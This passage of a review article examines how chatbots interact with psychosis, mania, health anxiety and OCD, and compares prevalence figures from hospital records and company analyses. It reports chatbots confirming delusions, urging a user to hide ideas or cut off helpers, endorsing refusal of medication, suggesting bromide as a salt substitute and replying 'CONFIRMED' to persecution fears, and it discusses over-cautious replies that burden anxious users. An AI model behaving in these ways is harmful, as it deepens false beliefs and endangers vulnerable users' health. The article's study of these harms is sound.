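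Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, propose a more direct way to study this. After a short conversation with a chatbot, researchers would ask people how certain they felt, whether they would still consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they were and how strongly they wanted to continue. They would also find out how each person slept that night. Certainty that repeatedly rose during conversations and fell between them would be better evidence of the chatbot's influence than a steady rise over a month. Morrin and colleagues have not shown that these research measures identify patients at risk.

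They also warn against inferring too much from the text. Two people can write much the same thing even if one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm and open to doubt. They add that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Someone who asks a chatbot whether he has completed life may be joking, or he may not have slept for a week.

Repeating the chatbot's wording is a more specific sign, because mania might explain why a patient talks about a grand discovery but not why he describes it in the chatbot's terms. In the mushroom case, the chatbot insisted that the man was using technology as a mirror, and he told his medical team the same. Shah and Morrin also suggest that he may have picked up the phrase "post-psychedelic integration" from the chatbot's advice on how to "integrate" the experience. But people who take psychedelics often use the word "integration", so he could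 have known it already.

When a patient and a chatbot use the same phrase, we can't tell from that alone who used it first. Ms. A asked the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother, and it later told her about a door that hadn't locked, so it may have been borrowing her language. The Danish student and the chatbot both spoke of "the Herd", but his psychiatrists don't say who coined the name.

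### The chatbot as witness

A chatbot can answer a question about a particular patient and then confirm its own answer. The man who took mushrooms asked it whether he was well, and it said he was. When he asked whether that was correct, it said yes. He later explained that he had relied on AI at home and at work for several years and had come to trust it. Its usefulness with ordinary tasks had led him to believe it on a psychiatric question, where his trust wasn't warranted.

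The 41-year-old used a chatbot's output as evidence in another way. He asked AI tools to generate symbols and thought one of the symbols resembled one from his childhood. A system that produces symbols on request gives a person many chances to find a resemblance.

Pierre and colleagues suggest that "deification", or treating a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence, may be a warning sign. They base this largely on research into why people in general trust AI, and Ms. A's case fits it only loosely. She thought ChatGPT was testing her, which gave it some special authority, but she also spoke of manipulating it. Quoting a chatbot is an even weaker sign, since many people now look up their symptoms this way. It is more worrying when a patient treats the chatbot's opinion as final and will no longer consider anyone else's.

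### Secrecy and withdrawal

The man who took mushrooms recalled he had started "ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors". The 13-year-old called her chatbot "a replacement friend", and the 19-year-old said Noah was "the only person that understands me". The Danish student hid his illness from the people treating him. He later admitted he had still been psychotic when he left hospital, but had known what to say to be discharged.

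Withdrawal and secrecy are common in psychosis without any chatbot, and patients may have good reasons to hide their beliefs from people who can detain them. The 13-year-old had already been lonely and bullied, and few teenagers show their parents their messages. Patients may therefore turn to a chatbot because they are already isolated. Pierre and colleagues call it a red flag when somebody prefers a chatbot to human company, but their case report includes little about whether Ms. A had withdrawn from anyone.

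Withdrawal is a stronger sign if the chatbot recommended it, as when it told the Danish student to keep his ideas from people who didn't understand. *Lost in Delusion*, the study with simulated users, includes a similar case in its table of published cases, of an adult with bipolar disorder whose chatbot encouraged them to cut off the people who were helping. Patients who are open about using a chatbot can still conceal something important. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some don't disclose what they have told it.

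### Long nights and public missions

All six patients used AI heavily, partly because doctors were unlikely to write up a case of AI-associated delusions in someone who rarely used it. Some of the reported use was extreme. The case table in *Lost in Delusion* includes a 30-year-old with grandiose delusions and severe sleep deprivation whose AI use reached over 1,400 messages in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes.

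Lost sleep could be a cause of the illness, a symptom of it or a result of using the chatbot. Ms. A had already missed a night's sleep when she started using the chatbot, and then spent another night talking to it. The 13-year-old said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to her chatbot, so she probably lost sleep to it long before the week in which she didn't sleep at all. Caldwell and Ho's patient lost sleep while working with AI, and they suspect this made him more unwell, which in turn made him work even longer. The order of events matters, and a family may remember it better than the patient.

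Normal sleep doesn't rule out the problem. The Danish student's family noticed on one trip that he was sleeping less, but his smartwatch recorded about eight hours a night for most of the two months in which he became ill.

Heavy use can also harm people who have no delusion. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes people who resemble patients in a manic episode and work with a chatbot on a project that seems enormously important to them. They neglect food, sleep and other people, but their ideas may not be clearly delusional. A clinician who asked only about strange beliefs would miss the problem.

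Approaches to public figures are rarer but easier for others to notice. The Danish student contacted politicians to help his country, and the 41-year-old called the police because he was afraid. The chatbot in the mushroom case encouraged the man to write to an academic who worked on AI and neuroscience, though Shah and Morrin don't say whether he did. Mania alone can explain most such approaches, since it makes people confident and sociable, but the chatbot may also give them a reason to think the recipient will be interested.

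### Refusing treatment

Four of the six patients refused or did not take some treatment, but only two are known to have done so with a chatbot's encouragement. One was the man who turned down olanzapine in the emergency department, and the other was the 19-year-old, whose chatbot agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons". The Danish student never took his olanzapine and the 41-year-old declined hospital admission, but nothing in either case connects these decisions to a chatbot's advice.

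Even a clear link may be only part of the explanation. The first man accepted olanzapine on the ward but stopped it again weeks later, after his care plan had banned ChatGPT. By then his doctors judged that he had the capacity to refuse. He may have disliked the drug or thought he no longer needed it. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas likewise acknowledge that their patient's poor insight may have contributed to his missed doses.

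Refusing treatment because of a chatbot is still one of the most useful signs, because the harm doesn't depend on where the delusion came from. A patient who would have become manic anyway is worse off if a chatbot persuades him to refuse treatment. The sign is also unusually easy to check, since a doctor can ask the patient why he doesn't want the tablets, and he may well explain.

### Patients and relatives notice different things

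*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gives some idea of these signs outside hospitals. It analyses 185 reports of harm, 95 by the people affected and 90 by others. Delusions appeared in 55.1% of the reports, lost sleep in 15.7% and mania in 8.6%. The last two figures are surprisingly low compared with the hospital cases, perhaps because hospital patients are more severely ill, or because the reports omit details that a doctor would ask about.

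| Sign | Reported by the person affected | Reported by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Loss of sleep | 18.9% | 12.2% |

The two columns describe different people, and those who can write about their own experience may have been less ill or have since recovered. But the pattern makes sense, because a person can feel unable to stop using a chatbot without anyone else noticing, whereas loss of insight is hard to see in oneself. When the man who took mushrooms reached the emergency department, he thought his main problem was that he couldn't sleep. His partner told the doctors that the chatbot seemed to be reinforcing and elaborating his beliefs.

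## Can it happen with beliefs that are not delusions?

A chatbot can also add content and certainty to false beliefs that are not delusions. Most of the patients in those case reports were ill enough to need hospital care, but many other people ask a chatbot about a racing heart, a low mood or a husband who has stopped answering texts. Their beliefs may be false without being delusions, because they would change their minds if the evidence went against them. Some of these people, though, suffer from too little certainty, and a chatbot can harm them even when everything it tells them is true.

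### Health anxiety

People with health anxiety worry excessively that they have, or will get, a serious illness. Psychologists use the term cyberchondria for repeatedly searching online about health and becoming more distressed while doing so. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.63 between health anxiety and cyberchondria, which is strong but doesn't show which one causes the other.

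In the usual account, someone notices a harmless sensation, such as a fast heartbeat, and takes it for a heart attack. The fear makes the heart beat faster, so they check their pulse or ask somebody. A reassuring answer calms them for a while, but it confirms that the sensation needed checking, so they check again next time. A chatbot makes checking easy because it answers at once and in detail. It may also answer the same question differently the second time, which gives them something new to worry about. This is still a hypothesis. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* states that nobody has yet established directly that generative AI causes cyberchondria.

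The most detailed record comes from a single patient. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) analyses three years of Pan's conversations with ChatGPT. Pan has panic disorder, and during attacks he often feared a heart attack or a stroke. He documented 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms, 31 of which involved ChatGPT, and sorted 792 of its replies by their main role.

| Main role of the reply | Replies |
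|---|---|
| Explained a symptom | 207 |
| Checked whether he needed outside help | 155 |
| Reassured him | 114 |
| Asked him to stop checking | 97 |
| Suggested something to do | 63 |
| Mixed, other or unclear | 156 |

In one episode he sent ChatGPT a blood-pressure reading and asked whether it was dangerous. ChatGPT replied that one reading did not establish an emergency. He measured again and sent the result. The chatbot assessed the new number but began to ask why he had taken it. When he wrote that he had "finally" got 125/79, it pointed out that he was waiting for a number that would make him feel safe, and asked him to stop. He then admitted to taking more than 30 measurements in half an hour. The record ends with the chatbot's advice to stop, so we don't know whether he did.

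Pan coded everything himself, and his coauthors did not see the private conversations. His full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years, but he was also seeing a counsellor every month and taking medication for much of that time. We therefore can't tell from the record whether ChatGPT helped or harmed him overall, only that an accurate, reasonable reply could be followed within minutes by another measurement.

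Overly cautious answers can also cause problems. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that such answers to health questions place a psychological burden on people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). It says these people should not use chatbots for reassurance but many probably will, some without knowing they have a disorder. A list of warning signs at the end of a reply may be sensible for most readers but give an anxious reader more things to rule out.

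In health anxiety, the sign to look for is fear that remains even when the feared illness changes, rather than the steadily growing conviction of some patients with delusions. When Pan's hands went numb during one attack, he stopped fearing a heart attack and began to fear a stroke. A clinician can ask what the patient did in the ten minutes after the chatbot's answer, and whether the worry ended or moved to another part of the body.

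### OCD and the harm in a correct answer

People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and do things to relieve the distress (compulsions). Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* compares it to repeated checking, with the added appeal that it can pass responsibility for the feared harm to someone else. For example, a husband who says the gas is off would share the blame if the house burned down.

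The relief that reassurance brings is temporary, and people who keep getting it don't find out what would have happened without it. In exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment, the patient deliberately faces the feared situation and refrains from the compulsion. If she touches a door handle without asking anyone about it and the catastrophe she predicted doesn't happen, the experience teaches her something that reassurance could not.

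Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that this learning depends on "therapeutic friction", meaning the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that the patient's surroundings don't remove. Relatives provide some friction by getting tired of the question. A chatbot keeps answering, and the patient can rephrase the question until the answer addresses her exact fear.

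Zaboski and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. Suppose the chatbot correctly says no, and she then asks whether a small cut on her finger makes a difference, and then whether the handle might have been wet. If the chatbot answers accurately each time, it passes all five of the tests proposed earlier, because it has added nothing to the fear, overstated nothing and set her against nobody. Yet by the tenth answer it may have strengthened a different false belief, that she can't safely leave the question open. The chatbot never states this belief, but it behaves as if the belief were true each time it answers. The tests therefore need an additional question about how many times she has already asked.

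It is well established that reassurance from other people weakens what patients learn from exposure, but Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether a chatbot's reassurance does the same. Elias Aboujaoude, who runs an OCD clinic at Stanford, told CrisisTalk that chatbots may be reinforcing anxious habits in his patients and, in some cases, causing new symptoms. This is a clinician's impression, and it fits a framework that Golden and Aboujaoude had already published, in which repeated chatbot use reinforces avoidance.

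Patients describe this pattern themselves. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsions involving AI: seeking reassurance, confessing or having the chatbot make decisions. Many knew what they were doing and asked how to stop, though one insisted that the reassurance always helped. The sample was not random, a single researcher coded it, and nobody confirmed the diagnoses, so the study shows that this happens but not how often.

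One person posted that they had started taking their worries to ChatGPT, and thought their friends believed they were better because the pestering had stopped. When relatives notice fewer questions, the person may be recovering or may just be asking a chatbot instead.

A large simulation seems at first to contradict all this. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored the chatbots' replies for concerning behaviour. Scores were highest with simulated psychosis and mania and lowest with OCD. They were also lowest when the user mainly wanted reassurance or short-term relief. In the OCD conversations, scores were higher when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky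 action.

Chatbots may really be safer with OCD than with mania. But each conversation lasted at most ten turns, and a compulsion can continue for months across hundreds of separate conversations. The researchers did score reassurance that promotes avoidance, but they had little chance to observe how a chatbot responds when someone asks the same question dozens of times.

People with OCD often recognise that a compulsion is excessive, so loss of insight is a poor guide to whether chatbot use is compulsive. A writer in Prospect recalled knowing that seeking reassurance online was a destructive OCD compulsion and turning to ChatGPT anyway. Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how the patient knew when to stop. Someone drafting a letter with a chatbot stops when the letter is finished, whereas someone using it compulsively stops when the answer "feels right". They have not yet tested how well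 this identifies compulsive use.

### Self-diagnosis and refused treatment

A person who has struggled to concentrate for years may ask a chatbot whether she has attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Her question already suggests a diagnosis, and she will probably describe the symptoms that made her think of it. Wallace's *Every Mental Health Practice Needs a Position on Clients’ Use of AI* describes work by Martin Paulus and John Torous on how language models can leave out relevant details, introduce unsupported ones and smooth contradictions into a plausible story. That story will leave out, for example, that she was sleeping four hours a night if she never mentioned it.

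There is little evidence on what happens after patients use AI to diagnose themselves. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,200 psychologists in 2026. Wallace reports that 39% had patients who had done this, while *The Parallel Consultation* reports 30%. Both report that 77% of the psychologists had patients who used AI, and 39% of 77% is 30%, so the 39% may be a share of that group and the 30% a share of everyone surveyed. Neither figure shows how many of the diagnoses were wrong or how many patients refused treatment because of them.

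Some self-diagnoses are right. Before ChatGPT existed, an emergency department found nothing wrong with Pan, and nobody suggested panic. He read about it himself and then saw a psychiatrist, who he says diagnosed panic disorder. Refusing treatment isn't a sign of a false belief, since a patient can understand a drug and decide that its side effects aren't worth it. Refusing an antidepressant is more worrying when a chatbot has convinced the patient that she was never depressed and she has heard no opposing argument.

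The main sign here is how the patient describes her symptoms. She may report "executive dysfunction" but be unable to say what happened on Tuesday when she tried to pay a bill. If she can describe what happened and consider other explanations for it, the label has done little harm. Chatbots can also make treatment more acceptable. Pan used ChatGPT to ask about medication between attacks, and over the three years he became less afraid of the drugs he had been prescribed, though his doctors presumably helped too.

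### A false medical premise and a case of poisoning

Sometimes a patient's question rests on a mistaken belief, and the chatbot's answer adds another mistake. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, noticed that all the advice concerned sodium, and decided to remove chloride from his diet instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

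He came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the hospital detained him. His blood bromide was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of normal, so he had been poisoned, though not by his neighbour. The psychosis subsided over three weeks of treatment, and he was still well without antipsychotics two weeks after he went home.

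His doctors never saw the chat log, so they can't know what ChatGPT told him or whether it warned him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The doctors suspect that the advice he read was about some other use, such as cleaning. If so, the chatbot may have told him something true about chemistry that became dangerous when he applied it to food. When Live Science asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to its terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

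This failure differs from the sycophancy that researchers usually measure. Fanous and colleagues, for example, counted how often chatbots gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user. The man with the salt didn't need to argue with the chatbot, because his mistaken premise, that chloride was harmful and he should replace it, could go unnoticed in an ordinary question. A pharmacist would probably have asked why he wanted a substitute.

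Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested chatbots with simulated users who wanted them to confirm a distorted belief. The chatbots' behaviour was moderately concerning on average, worse than with users who wanted reassurance but better than with those who wanted help with a risky action. Psychologically healthy simulated users made the same kinds of request and received significantly less concerning replies. But the researchers told the simulated users to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often a chatbot accepts a false medical premise from a real patient.

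### Suspicion of a partner

Wallace describes a composite patient based on the kinds of cases clinicians see. She suspects that her partner is having an affair and pastes his messages into a chatbot to find out what they mean. The chatbot can't determine what he intended, but it can always suggest what a late or oddly worded reply might mean. She returns with more messages, and by her next therapy session she has built a coherent case against him with the chatbot's help.

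A therapist also hears only one side, but sees her perhaps once a week, while the chatbot can interpret each message a minute after it arrives. The man she suspects could best correct her, but she has reason to discount what he tells her. The closest evidence available is Cheng and colleagues' work on quarrels, in which sycophantic replies left people surer that they were in the right, but it did not measure suspicion. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage at Psych Congress Elevate* reports a different case, described by the psychologist Andrea Gleim, in which someone relied on ChatGPT during live arguments to interpret what their partner meant and decide how to respond.

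Affairs are common enough that a woman who suspects her partner of having one may well be right, so a clinician can learn very little from the content of her suspicion. Comparing what has happened with what she has concluded is more useful. If she had three ambiguous messages in March and has the same three in May, but is now certain, the added certainty came from her interpretation. Wallace would be more concerned if the woman began to lose sleep, follow her partner or hold to the belief despite contrary evidence, because the belief may then be turning into a delusion.

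### When a chatbot corrects a belief

Chatbots can also leave people with more accurate beliefs. *The Parallel Consultation* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of ten studies, which found that language models' replies made medical communication seem clearer and easier to understand. Evaluators also rated the replies more empathetic than doctors' replies, by about one standard deviation. But a clear answer can be wrong, and none of the ten studies directly assessed long-term trust.

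Pan's record shows how a correction can last. During one attack, ChatGPT explained that fast breathing lowers carbon dioxide in the blood, which can make the hands and feet tingle. He could remember this explanation and use it the next time his hands went numb, whereas "You are safe" applies only to the moment he reads it. Over the three years, such explanations made familiar sensations less frightening, though an unfamiliar symptom could bring the fear back. They helped much less at the height of an attack, when he could read an instruction to breathe slowly and still be unable to follow it.

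A more structured chatbot may do better. Pan and colleagues cite a preliminary trial in which 41 patients with panic disorder received either a book or four weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy from a scripted chatbot with no language model. Panic became significantly less severe in the chatbot group but not in the book group. This doesn't establish that the chatbot was better, because one group can change significantly and the other not, even when the groups hardly differ. The trial also provides little evidence about general-purpose chatbots, which will discuss anything for as long as the user likes.

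What the user writes strongly affects how a chatbot replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues took the message that came just before a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply, rewrote it in a calmer form and let the same chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning. This helps explain why people with similar problems report opposite experiences. One person in Barkhuff's sample wrote that ChatGPT had refused to keep reassuring them, while another wrote that it had encouraged their compulsions.

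People who are frightened or ashamed are likely to leave out the information the chatbot most needs. ChatGPT recognised Pan's checking because he reported his readings one after another in the same conversation. If he had opened a new conversation for each of his 30 readings, and the product had carried nothing over between them, he could have received a sensible first answer each time.

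## How often does it happen, and to which patients?

Most attempts to count these cases concern severe illness, especially psychosis. The main figures come from two sets of hospital records and two chatbot companies. All are well below 1%, but they measure different things.

### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions involving AI, so Bergson and colleagues searched the centre's records to find out how common these were. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the records covered 215,712 people who received mental health care between 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT came out, and 15 April 2026.

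The researchers searched records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that had nothing to do with AI and those of patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that this left 73 patients, and that three raters read their notes and sorted the patients into groups. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (Kommersant), in *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), gives the share of each group who were having their first psychotic episode.

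| Group | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis": psychosis that the raters linked to chatbot use | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The first group makes up 0.013% of all patients, or about one in 7,700. This percentage is low partly because the 215,712 patients include everyone treated for depression, anxiety or anything else, but only those with psychosis could count as cases. If, hypothetically, 5% of the patients had psychosis, the rate among them would be 0.26%, or 20 times as high.

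The second group shows that a delusion about AI is weak evidence that a chatbot contributed to it. Some of these patients may have used a chatbot without anyone recording it, but people can also pick up ideas about AI from the news.

Using Torous's typology, the raters also judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. Only three chatbots counted as catalysts even though 17 patients were in a first episode, probably because symptoms often build up before a first episode, so a chatbot can amplify the suspicions of someone who has never seen a psychiatrist. But the raters had to judge from the notes whether the symptoms or the chatbot came first, and nobody has clinically validated their rating system. The single co-author case is also hard to interpret, because doctors seldom record what the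 chatbot wrote.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the whole period, about 16 would have come after that date. This fits the idea that sycophancy was to blame, but chatbots were also gaining users, and doctors who had read about "AI psychosis" were more likely to ask about chatbots. Only 15 of the 28 cases matched the search term "ChatGPT", so some of these patients may have been using another product.

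### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard had already carried out a similar search in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million people. According to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*, they searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these independently, settled disagreements by discussion and concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients.

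Only 11 of the 38 patients had delusions. Six cases concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five concerned patients with eating disorders who used a chatbot to fixate on calories. A few others involved mania, or compulsions like those of people with OCD who keep asking a chatbot for reassurance. The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, and the 11 with delusions are 0.02%, which is closer to what Bergson and colleagues were counting.

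The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. But a psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot told a patient his persecutors were real than that it explained his tablets clearly, so we can't conclude from these notes that chatbots help about as many patients as they harm.

### What the companies count

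OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people.

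OpenAI relies on automated detection, and acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, even a few mistakes can distort the count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 in every million users show such signs. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users will flag 240 people correctly and 500 by mistake. The measured rate would be 0.07%, more than double the true rate of 0.03%. The same problem affects any attempt to screen patients for something rare.

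Even a perfect detector would count people who seem ill, regardless of what ChatGPT said to them. A woman who writes to it during a manic episode is counted in the 0.07% even if it tells her to go to bed and ring her doctor.

A newer figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI's 0.07%, their figure depends on what the chatbot did. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated how likely the rest were to distort the user's view of reality, on a four-step scale from none to severe. "Severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, and 0.076% of conversations reached that level. In some of them, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to users who said they were being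 followed, and treated technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy.

In 0.048% of all conversations, there were also signs that the distortion had taken hold, such as the user having acted on a false belief. The researchers looked for these signs in conversations with a moderate rating too, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%. They consider it a probable minimum, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to report it.

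The researchers checked the ratings against human judgements, and more than 95% were within one step. That is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The 0.076% figure depends on where the line between those two falls.

### Four percentages that measure different things

| Where the figure comes from | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
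| Vanderbilt records | Patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | Everyone in mental health care over more than three years | 0.013% |
| Danish records | Patients whom a chatbot may have harmed in any way | Psychiatric patients over nearly three years | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in one week | 0.07% |
| Anthropic | Conversations in which Claude could severely distort the user's view of reality | Conversations in one week | 0.076% |

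Three of the four rates are almost identical, but only by coincidence. The Danish figure includes eating disorders, OpenAI's includes people ChatGPT responded to well, and Anthropic's includes fabrications told to healthy people. The rates also cover different time periods. If different people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, far more than 0.07% of ChatGPT's users would show them at some point in a year. One person with a persistent delusion could account for dozens of Claude conversations.

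None of the figures show how many of these people would have been ill anyway. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training who studies chatbots and mental health, mentions a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of mania, not a cause. Heavy chatbot use could also be an early sign of illness, and a search of medical records would find it whether or not it had done any harm.

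To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how often similar patients became psychotic or relapsed without using a chatbot. They can't get that rate from the neutral group at Vanderbilt, because its members had psychosis too.

### A wave that never came, or cases that nobody recorded?

Torous takes the lack of such patients at his clinic seriously, and he told the Harvard Gazette that psychiatrists in general are not seeing people come to hospital and say that AI caused their illness. He added that even when a chatbot seems to be the catalyst, the person has often been staying up all night and avoiding other people, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis.

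Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks the records show only "the tip of the iceberg" (quoted in Aarhus University's *New research*). Danish psychiatrists did not routinely ask about chatbots, so a case could enter the notes only if the patient or someone else brought it up. Mentions of possible harm rose over the period, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

He is almost certainly right that the notes miss most chatbot use. Only 126 of the Danish patients, about one in 430, had a chatbot mentioned in their notes. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. Those surveys covered the general population or people who already used chatbots, and estimates for patients are scarce. If only one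 in 20 of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would still be about 2,700 people.

The notes may not miss harm to the same extent, because a patient who quotes ChatGPT while refusing medication is much more likely to appear in them than one who asks it for recipes. The 38 cases therefore can't simply be multiplied by 20. Some recorded cases may also involve no harm from the chatbot. In six of the Vanderbilt cases, it was only the object of the patient's delusion.

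Torous's impression is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on patients knowing what affected them and saying so. The man who took mushrooms thought his main problem was insomnia. The student who believed in "the Herd" did mention ChatGPT when he reached hospital, but nobody followed it up.

The two views also conflict less than they seem to. After May 2024, the Vanderbilt study found about one case a month across the medical centre, so many of the psychiatrists there could have gone two years without meeting one. The number of cases the notes missed is unknown, but if they missed nine in every ten, the true total would be 280, which is still only about one patient in 770. Most clinicians would not experience that as a wave, though it would matter a great deal to the patients.

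### Which patients are at risk?

Early psychosis is the risk factor with the best data. In the Vanderbilt study, 17 of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis" were in a first episode, a significantly higher share than in either of the other groups. The neutral group is a particularly useful comparison because its patients also had psychosis and used chatbots. Only three of the 17 patients in that group were in a first episode.

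However, doctors tend to question a new patient more thoroughly than one whose illness they have known for years, so they may be more likely to discover a chatbot's role in a first episode. Raters may also find it easier to blame a chatbot when there is no earlier illness to explain the symptoms.

Julia Sheffield, a psychologist who worked on the study, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what they are experiencing. This fits the clinical view that a delusion is the best explanation a patient has found for a strange experience. But it is her interpretation, because the records show who became ill, not what they wanted from the chatbot.

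Age is harder to separate from this. Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) reports that the patients with "AI psychosis" were younger than the others, but young people have most first episodes and also use chatbots more. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 ask generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins at those ages, so many people would be talking to a chatbot when they first became ill even if it had no effect on them.

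The patients with "AI psychosis" did not differ from the others in hospital admissions, psychiatric prescriptions or suicide attempts. A history of severe illness therefore doesn't seem to identify the patients at risk, although a study with 28 cases could easily miss a moderate difference. Nineteen of the 28 were men, but so were almost two-thirds of all 73 patients, so the study gives little reason to think men are at greater risk.

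Sharma and colleagues used a model to rate users' emotional attachment to Claude, their dependence on it, their tendency to treat it as an authority and their general vulnerability, such as being in a crisis or isolated. Conversations with higher ratings on any of these were more likely to carry a risk of distorted beliefs, judgements or actions. In conversations with such a risk, signs that it had led to actual harm were most strongly associated with attachment and with treating Claude as an authority. But the same model rated both the user and the harm from the same conversation. If a man writes that only Claude understands the plot against him, that one sentence could raise his scores for both attachment and distorted belief. The study also didn't follow users over time, so the attachment could have come after the false belief.

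Other suggested risk factors rest mainly on clinical opinion. Torous lists conversations of thousands of messages, the belief that the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps speaking to it aloud instead of typing. He takes these from public reports of harm and says they don't mean harm will follow. The first two were also common in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, but that study had no comparison group. Lost sleep and drug use appear repeatedly in case reports, which also lack comparison groups.

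Østergaard advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots. This is sensible because a relapse can do them serious harm, but his study did not compare their risk with that of other patients who use chatbots equally often. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he says nobody knows for sure. His view is difficult to test because doctors can nearly always find some vulnerability once a person has fallen ill; even the student who believed in "the Herd" had been under strain.

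## Do newer chatbots still do it?

Many of the people described so far were talking to GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in 2026. In tests, some newer models endorse delusions far less often, but others still do so readily. A model that responds well to a first message may also respond worse after several hundred.

### Seventy-nine psychotic messages

The best-known test used single messages. Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send to ChatGPT (*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, 2026). They based the messages on a clinical interview for people at risk of psychosis and covered unusual beliefs, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They also wrote a control for each message, with similar length and structure but no psychotic content.

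The Washington Times (2026) describes one pair of messages. In the psychotic message, a woman suspects that a clone has replaced her husband. In the control, a woman wants to confront her husband about a possible affair. ChatGPT told the second woman it was sorry she was going through this. It wrote to the first woman, "Whoa, that sounds intense! What kind of suspicious things has he been doing?" and offered to help her spot the clues.

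On 28 and 29 August 2025, Shen and colleagues sent every message once to each of three versions of ChatGPT, starting a new session each time. Two clinicians rated each reply 0 (completely appropriate), 1 (somewhat appropriate) or 2 (completely inappropriate), without knowing which version had written it. When their ratings differed by one point, the researchers used the more lenient one. The table compares the psychotic messages with the controls for each version.

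| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio for a worse rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 43.37 | 18.44 to 112.80 |
| GPT-4o (since retired) | 14.15 | 6.12 to 37.23 |
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9.08 | 4.24 to 21.02 |

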